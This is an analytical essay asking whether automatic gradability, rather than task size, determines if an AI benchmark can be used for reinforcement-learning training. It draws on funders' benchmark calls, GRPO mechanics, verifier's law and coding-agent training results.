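# Does Automatic Grading, Rather Than Task Size, Make an AI Benchmark Usable for Training?

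## The claim, and the funding question behind it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or a paid job that would take a professional a week. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders use those scores to judge what the model can do. Developers can also train on the tasks, which has led to disagreement about which benchmarks deserve funding. Some funders and researchers hope that benchmarks of whole, consequential tasks will inform the public while giving developers little to train on, and that training material will come from tests of isolated skills instead. The opposing view is that task size matters little, and that developers can train on any task a computer can score cheaply and reliably.

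An attempt is one complete try at a task by a model, and a grader is whatever scores it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, compares three kinds of grader. A program, such as a set of software tests, is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it may reject a good answer that doesn't match a fixed pattern. A language model handles open-ended work better, but its scores vary from run to run and people have to calibrate it against human judgments. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A task is automatically gradable if attempts at it can be scored cheaply, quickly and reliably without a person.

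In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely. These scores are called rewards. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks, a setting to act in and a grader, arranged so that the training algorithm can use the scores to update the weights.

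A benchmark differs little from such an environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, found that the same environment can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or for producing good examples for a model to imitate. In the documentation for its training toolkit, the AI company Thinking Machines sets up each benchmark as an environment, with the grader's output as the reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran reinforcement learning directly on benchmarks' test sets. They did this to criticise the benchmarks, since training on the separate training sets gave nearly the same scores, but the experiment also shows that someone who has the tasks and the grader can start training on them.

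The cost of grading matters because each task is attempted many times. Barber and Denain's interviewees talk of 64 or 128 attempts at a single task. For example, if an expert needed half an hour to grade each attempt, one pass through 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each would take 32,000 hours of grading, or about sixteen working years.

Task granularity is how much of a real piece of work one task covers, ranging from component skills to whole tasks. Component skills are abilities that people use inside larger tasks and that a benchmark can test on their own. Whole tasks run from the instruction to the finished result, as a client or employer would assign them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes the difference as one between narrowly scoped tasks and messier, open-ended jobs. In a phishing attack, for example, the whole task is tricking a particular person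 into giving up a password, while the component skills include researching the target, writing the email and copying a login page. Granularity is different from difficulty, since many component skills are hard and many whole jobs are easy.

A capabilities externality, a term from the literature on AI risk, is the unintended speeding-up of AI capabilities by work done for another purpose, in this case measurement. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire by making it more powerful, and they want researchers to judge their work by the balance between safety and general capabilities.

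### What Open Philanthropy asked for

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced two funding rounds in November 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. One round sought benchmarks for LLM agents, which are large language models connected to a program that lets them act over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Planned grants ranged from $0.3 million to $3 million. By the time the round closed in July 2024, the foundation had committed $25 million, some of it to benchmarks that government testers later used.

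A disagreement among experts about AI agents prompted the funding round. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement, because most put self-contained questions to a chatbot, and the few that tested agents used games or small errands on the web. Even perfect performance on those errands wouldn't show how close an agent was to replacing an accountant. Open Philanthropy wanted tests from which people could extrapolate to three large effects: agents taking over common professions, causing large-scale destruction, and speeding up research, especially AI research.

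The foundation ranked proposals by what it called the three Cs. The first was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how closely a test score reflects what it is meant to measure. Here that was near-term impact on the world, so tasks from real professions had an advantage over chess or video games. The second was consequential tasks. The hardest items in a benchmark should take a typical expert a few hours or more, and the foundation cited Mustafa Suleyman, the entrepreneur, for an extreme example, which was to tell the AI to go and make a million dollars. The third was a continuous scale, so that scores would rise gradually as models improved and give some warning, whereas scores on several older benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50%. To make scores more continuous, the foundation suggested partial credit for unfinished work, easier tasks modelled on the subtasks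 of the hard ones, and tasks with a natural quantity to improve.

It would accept a benchmark that was expensive to run, not exactly reproducible, or small. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, compared with 812 in WebArena, a well-known set of web errands. It would also accept one that wasn't "cheap and objective to score", because people could grade the work using their judgement. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give the example of call centres, where whether AI has surpassed the staff depends on what customers prefer.

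The document treats task size and gradability as separate properties that are hard to combine. Open Philanthropy expected a "fundamental tension" between the three Cs and the conveniences it was willing to drop, including cheap scoring. If large tasks were inherently ungradable, there would have been nothing to trade off. The tension also doesn't apply to every large task. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, points to software projects that may take people weeks but have specifications precise enough for an AI system to keep improving its solution against them.

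Not all three Cs lead away from training, either. Partial credit and a ladder of easier tasks give a weak model something to score on, which is what a developer wants when training one. The people Barber and Denain interviewed want the same spread of difficulty in the environments they buy and build. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which succeeded the first round, went further. It required harder, longer tasks that take world-class experts days and that force the model to find the necessary subtasks and chain them together unaided. It also counted fine-grained scores and feedback along the way, for instance from automatic graders, as a bonus. The funder would therefore have favored a benchmark that combined very large tasks with automatic grading. The 2025 call did ask applicants to hold back representative private test sets from publication, but chiefly to keep scores reliable.

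In its 2023 call, the foundation argues for whole tasks because of what people can learn from them. It does not argue that large tasks are safe to publish because developers can't train on them. It acknowledges a plausible argument that such benchmarks could hasten dangerous AI, but judges the benefits to be larger. The webinar slides add one remedy, withholding some benchmarks from release, which works by limiting access regardless of task size.

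A commenter in the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* recalls a related defence, that a certain benchmark was good for measuring a capability but of little use for training it, because its tasks covered only a small fraction of the domain. That defence depends on coverage, a third property alongside automatic grading and task size. Coverage is easy to confuse with task size because benchmarks of whole tasks tend to contain few of them. If ten week-long tasks turn out to be poor training material, the reason may well be their small number rather than their length.

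### Cotra's survey

Before the launch, Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, surveyed informed people to check whether they thought it would do harm. She chose 47 people, all relatively senior and with several years of full-time work on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to cover the main camps (academics, staff of AI companies, policy people, and the pessimists around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and to pick people with views of their own. She asked whether the programme would be positive or negative, leaving aside other uses of the money and time. Of the 30 who replied, 11 answered "positive", 14 leaned positive, one leaned negative, none answered "negative", and four had no idea.

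The survey is weaker evidence on acceleration than it looks. Cotra asked about the balance of good and harm, and her covering email already said that she expected the work to shorten the time to superhuman AI. A respondent could agree with that and still answer "positive". Cotra also chose the sample for her own proposal, from a single field, and 17 of the 47 people didn't answer. But she only wanted to know whether most thoughtful people in her field would rather she stopped, and the survey seems good enough for that. It also shows some unease that the final tally doesn't reflect. On first instinct, only 16 of the 30 respondents liked the idea, and 11 felt torn.

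None of her questions touched on task size or grading. Among the few answers she had permission to publish in full, the closest came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He leaned positive but said it depended on how much work on more capable agents the money would pay for, and he would have objected to a $5 million run training models on game environments. Nate Soares had no idea either way, but he doubted the benefit and expected evaluations to give a false sense of security. A reader made a similar complaint beneath Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the notice for the 2025 round, arguing that evaluations feed into forms of governance that don't work. If that is right, the benefit of evaluations wouldn't justify even a small externality.

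Cotra thought good measurements might accelerate AI progress in two main ways. They might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, and they might help researchers improve their designs and training methods faster. Neither requires training on the benchmark's own tasks. The essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* also concedes that publishing tasks and results may increase investment in AI, but concludes that the publicity still reduces risk.

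### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that grading matters and size doesn't can mean either of two things. In its weak form, it means that reinforcement learning requires a usable grader and that size is secondary. Longer tasks may make learning slower or more expensive, but they don't make a benchmark unusable. This is close to what the AI researcher Jason Wei calls verifier's law, the idea that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. A usable grader is still not sufficient, because a model that fails every attempt learns nothing from a benchmark even if the grading is perfect.

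In its strong form, the claim is that task size doesn't affect whether developers can train on a benchmark, and therefore doesn't affect the benchmark's capabilities externalities. The second part needs its own defence, even if the first is true. A benchmark perfectly suited to training wouldn't speed up capabilities progress if every developer already had thousands of tasks like it. And a benchmark that nobody can train on might still speed up progress, because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika observe, good benchmarks make research goals concrete and set large communities to work on them. Size could easily matter there, since an investor will care more about an AI that earned a million dollars than about one that can copy a login page.

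Four benchmarks help show what each form predicts. Anthropic's guide describes Terminal-Bench as a test of end-to-end technical tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source, with programs that check the results. It describes BrowseComp as a test of finding obscure facts on the open web, with questions that are hard to solve but easy to verify. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's finished freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. In the yearly general translation task at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), human annotators score translated passages.

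| | Automatic grading | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole task** | Terminal-Bench | Remote Labor Index |
| **Component skill** | BrowseComp | WMT general translation task |

Under both the weak and strong forms of the claim, a developer can train on tasks like those in BrowseComp and Terminal-Bench. Under the weak form, training on Terminal-Bench may take more computing power, or a stronger starting model, than training on BrowseComp. The strong form rules this out and includes the further claim that publishing a benchmark like Terminal-Bench accelerates AI as much as publishing one like BrowseComp, other things being equal.

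Both forms of the claim predict that developers can't practically run reinforcement learning on the Remote Labor Index or the WMT task as long as people do the grading. Only the strong form implies that the freelance projects are no safer to publish than the translated passages, since the two differ only in size. But people may not always do the grading. Researchers already train automatic translation metrics on the scores that WMT's annotators produce, and a good enough metric would move the task one column to the left.

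The hope that whole tasks are safe sorts the same table by row, or task size. Like the claim about automatic grading, it counts BrowseComp as training material and the Remote Labor Index as hard to train on. The two disagree about the other benchmarks. If whole tasks are safe, Terminal-Bench should be poor training material despite its automatic grader, and the WMT task should be exposed despite having no grader that a computer can run. Most of the money depends on benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, because they fit both funding rounds and what developers want. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that the industry was moving toward full end-to-end tasks.

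## How a graded test becomes a training environment

A training algorithm uses very little information from a task, and that information determines whether developers can train on Terminal-Bench as easily as on BrowseComp.

### The training loop

Much current training of this kind is based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of attempts at a task from the set, which differ because it chooses its words partly by chance. The grader scores every attempt. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The updated model then makes the next group of attempts. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues,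 2025), a report on a 106-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, describes 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks in every round.

Researchers call the result of the comparison the advantage. For attempt i it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, mean(r) is the average score in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread.

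Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two of them pass, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. With one pass, the passing attempt would get an advantage of about +2.65, and with four passes, each would get +1, so the algorithm reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens more often as the pass rate nears zero.

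The algorithm then gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in an attempt that attempt's advantage. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that made the attempt, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training raises the total of these products, which makes the tokens of good attempts more likely and the tokens of bad ones less likely. GRPO also ignores changes in the ratio beyond a set limit, a safeguard called clipping, and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

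The formula uses only the scores, so two passes and six failures give the same eight advantages whether the model was looking up an obscure fact or building the Linux kernel. It also doesn't depend on where the scores come from. DeepSeek's came from a second trained model, and training with them raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which uses competition problems. The training set was about 144,000 questions related to those two benchmarks.

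The original GRPO algorithm did account for length in one place. It divided each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a long failed attempt got a weaker penalty than a token in a short one. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops this division because it biases the updates. The division depended on how much the model had written, not on how much of a job the task covered.

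Developers now mostly use variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would become 0.75 and −0.25. DAPO sets different clipping limits for increases and decreases, and removes the penalty for drifting. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole attempt instead of one per token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) surveys many more and finds that they refine the advantage, the probability ratio or the clipping, none of which depends on a task's scope. No variant is clearly the best. Senghaas and colleagues leave out the standard deviation, and saw rewards collapse when they tested GSPO. But Surge AI, which sells training data, used GSPO in October 2026 to train a trillion-parameter model.

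### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's verifier's law ties ease of training to ease of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he starts from the fact that some solutions are much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. He then equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create a reinforcement-learning environment, and breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

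1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Task size isn't one of the listed conditions, but it could make some of them harder to meet. Agreement about a result seems to depend more on the subject than on size. Good translators will disagree about the translation of a single paragraph, but people can agree on whether something as large as the Linux kernel builds.

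The time needed to check a solution doesn't closely follow the size of the task either. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which a layperson can check quickly. He also mentions a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test. The Instagram example slightly understates the work of checking, since clicking around a website won't reveal whether it leaks passwords, and testing a large program properly takes longer than a few seconds. But a developer pays for the attempt as well as the check, and ten minutes of testing adds little to the cost of a three-hour attempt.

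Whether many checks can run at once depends mainly on whether the grader is software. A developer can copy a test program onto a thousand machines, and larger tasks just need larger machines. Copying a laboratory is much harder, even for a small experiment.

Task size probably does the most harm by making grades noisier, because a finished product can be bad in more ways than its tests cover. Grades on small tasks can be noisy too. Senghaas and colleagues found that a program for checking maths answers rejected a non-negligible share of correct ones, so they had a language model recheck every rejection.

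The last condition favours large tasks. A software change that meets three of its twelve requirements can earn a quarter of the marks, whereas an answer about an obscure fact is right or wrong. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail scores over many examples also gives a continuous score, but that score is for the whole benchmark. It can't rank eight failed attempts at the same task, which GRPO would need.

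Wei's law is an informal generalisation. He calls the ease of training "proportional" to verifiability but gives no unit for either, so nobody could check the proportion. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, but a defender could always say that a task still unsolved was never solvable.

Wei's historical evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore put most of their effort into benchmarks that were easy to grade. AI may have solved those because they were easy to grade or because so many people worked on them, and there are no equally popular, hard-to-grade benchmarks to compare them with. Wei's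 argument from mechanism is better. Fast, reliable grading lets a developer make many informative updates to the weights, as happens in the GRPO loop.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Whoever builds a benchmark with an automatic grader has already done that work for anyone who later wants to train on it.

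### Shared software

Developers can train on most benchmarks without converting them, because the same software often runs both training and evaluation. Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 with Prime Intellect's verifiers library, in which an environment is a small package of code. The package includes a dataset, and each row contains a task and whatever the grader needs, such as the correct answer or a set of tests. One function runs an attempt, and a scoring component turns the finished attempt into a number. (The library calls this component a "Rubric", but it can be an ordinary program.) Training and evaluation use the same function and scoring component. During a training run, the system mixes evaluation tasks with training tasks and sends both to the same machines.

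Prime Intellect also runs a public registry, the Environments Hub, where people published more than 500 environments within a few months. A developer can install one and start training without changing the training code. The registry also includes the team's versions of the benchmarks it used to test INTELLECT-3. One of these is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so anyone who wanted to train on GPQA could find it there in a format that the training program accepts.

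Will Brown, who wrote the library, describes an evaluation as an environment that people use to measure performance rather than to train. He gave SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software issues to fix) and Terminal-Bench as examples in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. Brown's company sells tools for training in environments, so he has a reason to stress how versatile environments are. But the library's code is public, and the toolkit from Thinking Machines treats benchmarks the same way.

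The interviewer, Sonya Huang, was skeptical at first because she thought of an environment as a world that changes as the model acts in it, and of an evaluation as a list of questions. Brown replied that many evaluations had been lists of questions a year or two earlier, but that the two ideas had since merged. His answer gives a reason to doubt that making a benchmark out of whole tasks keeps it from being used for training. Such a benchmark has to include a working environment, such as a computer with the right files and programs installed, and developers need that kind of environment to train agents.

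### What a grader doesn't supply

A training environment needs more than a good grader. The algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so each attempt has to start from the same conditions, and many have to run in parallel for training to finish in a reasonable time. For programming problems, Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated computers simulated in software) at once. For software engineering tasks, they stored over 20,000 ready-made sandboxes, each with a software project already installed. Standard tools for managing sandboxes slowed down so badly at this scale that the team built its own.

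Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI to go and make a million dollars would make a poor training environment, even though a program could grade the result instantly by reading the bank balance. Nobody can rewind the market to let the model try again from the same moment, and 64 copies trying at once would compete for the same customers. A whole task like this is hard to train on for reasons unrelated to grading. A simulated market would remove these obstacles, if anyone could make one realistic enough.

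Training also requires many distinct tasks, since a model that sees only a few may memorize their solutions. Prime Intellect's collection had about 21,200 maths problems, 29,300 science problems, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming problems, though only 2,200 web research questions for reinforcement learning. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was willing to fund benchmarks of ten or twenty tasks. Wei describes an exception, Google's AlphaEvolve, which can work on a single problem by repeatedly proposing and checking solutions. That is enough if the developer wants the answer to that problem, such as a better way to pack hexagons, but it doesn't make a model more capable in general.

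The third requirement is a model that sometimes succeeds. Before training, *SWE-Universe* (2026) tested the starting model on its tasks and removed those that were too hard or too easy for it. A benchmark can therefore be useful for training one model but not another. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), neither of the two models compared solved any tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks that add new features to existing software. Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, solves 31% of the tasks.

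In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes trying reinforcement learning on SWE-bench with one or a few graphics processors. The runs first collapsed and then, once stabilised, didn't learn. Verma's explanation is that a model with 14 billion parameters is too weak to solve bugs that involve a whole software project, and the remedy was to have the model learn from a stronger one. Model size may not be the full explanation, since *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* lists a model of the same size that solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, after reinforcement learning.

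### EnvBench, a component skill

In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tasks from EnvBench, a published benchmark that tests whether a model can set up a software project. The Python part of the benchmark has 329 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each one, the model writes a script to install everything the project depends on. The grader runs the script, which passes if it finishes without an error and a program called Pyright then finds no missing components.

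The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. They trained on 228 of the projects, held back 96 to test for memorisation, and left out five for technical reasons. They first had the model imitate 2,500 scripts from a larger model, all of which had run without errors. They then used reinforcement learning with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, and had the model make one attempt at a task at a time instead of a group of attempts.

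To set the rewards during training on EnvBench, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, predict what the benchmark's grader would find, because running every script on its own isolated computer would have been too much of a burden. An empty answer scored −1, a script predicted to crash scored 0, and any other script scored 1 minus 0.01 for each missing component, with a minimum of 0. EnvBench has small tasks and a fully automatic grader, but the grader was still too inconvenient to use for training rewards. The researchers used it for the final evaluation.

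Before training, the model set up an average of 2.6 of the 329 projects per run. Afterwards it set up 19, level with GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, though it still failed on about 94% of the projects. Imitation alone reached 13.0 and reinforcement learning alone 11.8, so some of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. On the 96 projects held out of training, the average rose from 0.2 to 5.2, or about 5%. This is close to the success rate on the other projects, so the model had learned something more general than the solutions to its training tasks.

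The training also helped on Repo2Run, a benchmark that tests the same skill on 420 other projects but checks the result differently. Given five attempts at each project, the model succeeded on 103, up from 32. On an early version of Terminal-Bench, which has longer and more varied tasks, its successes fell from 8 to 4. The version trained only with reinforcement learning rose from 8 to 9, which suggests that the imitation stage caused the drop.

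### Whole tasks in software engineering

The best recent evidence on whole tasks comes from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). The three researchers, who work at Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code using 1,700 tasks that experts had written for the company. In 1,000 of them, the model gets a real software project and a request for a specific change. In the other 700, it gets a working computer and has to produce a finished result on it.

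Programs did all the grading. Each task had hidden tests for what the request asked for, and the reward was the share of those tests that the model's work passed. The software projects also had tests for features that already worked, and if the model broke any of those features, the reward fell to zero. For example, a model that met all twelve requirements but broke one existing feature would earn nothing, while one that met three of the twelve and broke nothing would earn 0.25. The model made eight attempts at each task and went through the collection about once, on 64 graphics processors.

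The team then tested the model on six published benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks it solved in a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the tasks ask for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Fixes that involve several files | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | New features in existing software | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4 | 82.0 |
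| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | A revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Complete software systems | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The training tasks follow the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but Mehta and colleagues checked them against all six benchmarks and found no overlap. They had collected the tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out. Keeping the benchmarks' test tasks secret would not have prevented this training, because the developers needed only the format and experts who could write new tasks in it.

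SWE-Marathon provides the strongest evidence against the view that whole tasks are safe. Experts estimated that some of its tasks would take a person up to 400 hours, and the training set contained nothing on that scale. But the benchmark has only 20 tasks, and the gain was from one solved to five. The other gains were measured on more tasks, and when the team pooled the results, the improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

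The team read the model's attempts on DeepSWE and found that most of the failures before training were near misses. Half of the failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. The untrained model would forget a requirement, or test only the cases its code already handled. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved, and the team concludes that it had learned more about how to finish a job than new facts about programming. Training with a grader that gives partial credit can teach this because attempts that come closer to a full solution earn more reward.

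Surge AI profits if developers believe its tasks work, and it ran the evaluation itself, with one run per benchmark. The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public sources. Using the public score makes the DeepSWE gain look smaller, because the company's own test of the untrained model gave a lower score, 26.5%. The company has no test of its own to compare with the public score for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

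Other groups have reported similar gains, which makes the result easier to believe. *SeamlessFlow* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 10,000 tasks built from real GitHub issues, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 45.8%. *SWE-Universe* used a simple pass-or-fail reward to raise a smaller Qwen model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32% to 42.0%, although the second figure is the peak of the training curve and may overstate the gain. Training tasks may not need to be based on real issues. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), models trained on recorded attempts at real issues solved 28.0% of a benchmark's tasks, and models trained on attempts at computer-generated issues solved 27.8%.

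These results support the weak form of the claim, since developers trained models on whole tasks once they had automatic graders for them. The results can't show that whole tasks are as easy to train on as component skills, because Kimi K2.7 Code has over a hundred times as many parameters as the model that Kovrigin and colleagues trained, and the two teams used different algorithms and rewards. A fair test would vary only the length of the tasks and keep the model, algorithm and grader the same.

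## What task length does to the learning signal

A grader can score every attempt correctly and still give a developer nothing to train on. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of attempts at the same task. A longer task gives the model more chances to go wrong, so it may fail every attempt and get the same score each time. This is the strongest technical argument that task size matters. How well it holds depends on how good the model already is and whether the grader gives partial credit.

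### Groups that teach nothing

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p and makes G attempts at it. The chance that all of them pass is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. A mixed group, with at least one pass and at least one failure, therefore has probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Task length affects the learning signal through p. In a simplified picture, a long task takes n steps, one wrong step ruins the attempt, and the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, so p = q^n. The table gives the results for groups of 8 attempts, which Mehta and colleagues used, and of 64, which DeepSeek used.

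| Chance of getting a step right (q) | Steps (n) | Pass rate (p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.8% | 20% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 61% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With q = 0.7, a developer can train on the ten-step task but would waste nearly all the computing power spent on the twenty-step one. Only one group in twenty would be mixed, so the model would make about 1,280 attempts for every group it could learn from. The grader is perfect in both cases. So for a given model and a pass-or-fail score, size does affect whether a developer can train on a task, and the strong form of the claim is wrong.

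But the same twenty-step task becomes usable if the model gets each step right 90% of the time instead of 70%, because almost every group of 64 is then mixed. Solving p = q^n for n gives the longest task on which a model still reaches a chosen pass rate. For a pass rate of 2.5%, that is about 10 steps when q is 0.7, 35 when it is 0.9 and 367 when it is 0.99. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can learn from.

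The same arithmetic shows that training can start well before a model is good at a task. A chain on which the model succeeds 2.5% of the time is about five times as long as one on which it succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If this picture is roughly right, a benchmark whose tasks are too long for training when a funder pays for it may be usable by the time it is widely known.

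Without that improvement in the model, extra attempts soon become impractical. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a simulated task in which the model needed more than 12 million attempts to succeed once. At q = 0.7, a chain of about 46 steps would be as hard.

### The pass rates developers ask for

People who build training tasks give similar figures. Barber and Denain, who published their findings in early 2026, interviewed nine people by call and nine in writing. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

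The two versions of the requirement differ slightly. One success in 64 is 1.6%, and one in 128 is 0.8%. At a true pass rate of 2.5%, about 80% of groups of 64 would contain both successes and failures, compared with about 63% at a pass rate of 1.6%. Either threshold is low enough that a model can fail a task 97 times in 100 and still learn from it, if the developer can run large enough groups.

Some interviewees would even accept tasks that the model never passes, as long as they were mixed with tasks it passes 5% and 30% of the time. As the model learns from the easier tasks, it starts to pass some that it used to fail every time. But a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, and one founder wanted another person to solve such a task without help before trusting it. One interviewee would drop a task once the pass rate reached about 70%.

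Eighteen mostly anonymous people are not a random sample of the industry, and those who sell environments benefit from describing demand for them. But their requirement about pass rates follows from the algorithm, so their statements aren't the only evidence for it. They also reported growing interest in longer tasks, in both programming and office work. Buyers would have little reason to want longer tasks if length alone made them useless for training.

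### What the simple picture leaves out

Real steps aren't independent, and a wrong one doesn't always ruin the attempt. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests, see the failure and fix it, and so can a model. Suppose the model still gets 70% of steps right at first but notices and repairs half of its mistakes. Its effective q is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. The pass rate on twenty steps rises from 0.08% to 3.9%, and the share of mixed groups of 64 rises from 5% to 92%.

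Longer attempts give a model more room to make both useful and needless repairs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained at different horizons to do command-line work. The model with the longest horizon, labelled 16K, was the most persistent, which helped on tasks that required recovery. On one task, however, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five for a shorter-horizon model, and took nearly twice as many rounds of interaction. On another, it often wrote a working script, then broke it while correcting a minor formatting problem. Eight attempts per task is a small sample, but the behaviour in the failed attempts is consistent with the scores.

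Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose that in half of its attempts a model understands the assignment and gets 95% of the steps right, and that in the other half it misreads it and gets 45% right. Its average is still 70%, but it completes a twenty-step task in about 18% of attempts instead of 0.08%, because attempts that start well usually continue well.

That helps training only if the misreading varies between attempts at the same task. If the model always understands half of the tasks and always misreads the rest, it will pass the first half 36% of the time and the second half almost never. The average pass rate is still 18%, but the model learns nothing from half of the benchmark. A developer therefore has to check each task's pass rate, because the overall score can overstate or understate how useful the benchmark is for training.

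The picture also treats all steps as equally hard. In a real job, a model may do nineteen steps easily and fail because it lacks the skill for the twentieth, rather than because the job is long. No practical number of attempts will help much then, and shortening the task won't help either unless the developer removes that step.

### The cost of a long attempt

A long attempt takes more computation even when the model succeeds often enough to learn. It has more tokens, and each new token usually takes more work to generate because the model has more preceding text to process. According to *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the memory and computation needed for training rise so steeply with length that very long attempts become impractical. The paper proposes training on shorter stretches and changing how the model generates text, so that it can keep going for longer when people use it. Simply cutting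 attempts off at a limit doesn't work, because the model is rewarded only for finishing within the limit and learns to stop early.

Long tasks also delay grading. If an attempt takes many hours, the model's weights may have changed several times before the grader scores it, so the training algorithm learns from the behaviour of an out-of-date model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay on the blog beren.io, notes that even moderate differences between the language model making the attempts and the one in training can cause progress to stall or collapse. A developer can wait for all the attempts to finish before updating the weights, but the processors that finish first then sit idle.

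The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument about efficiency in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning, a language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Ord estimates that the model gets about three bits of information from each token for most of that stage. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most one bit from a whole attempt.

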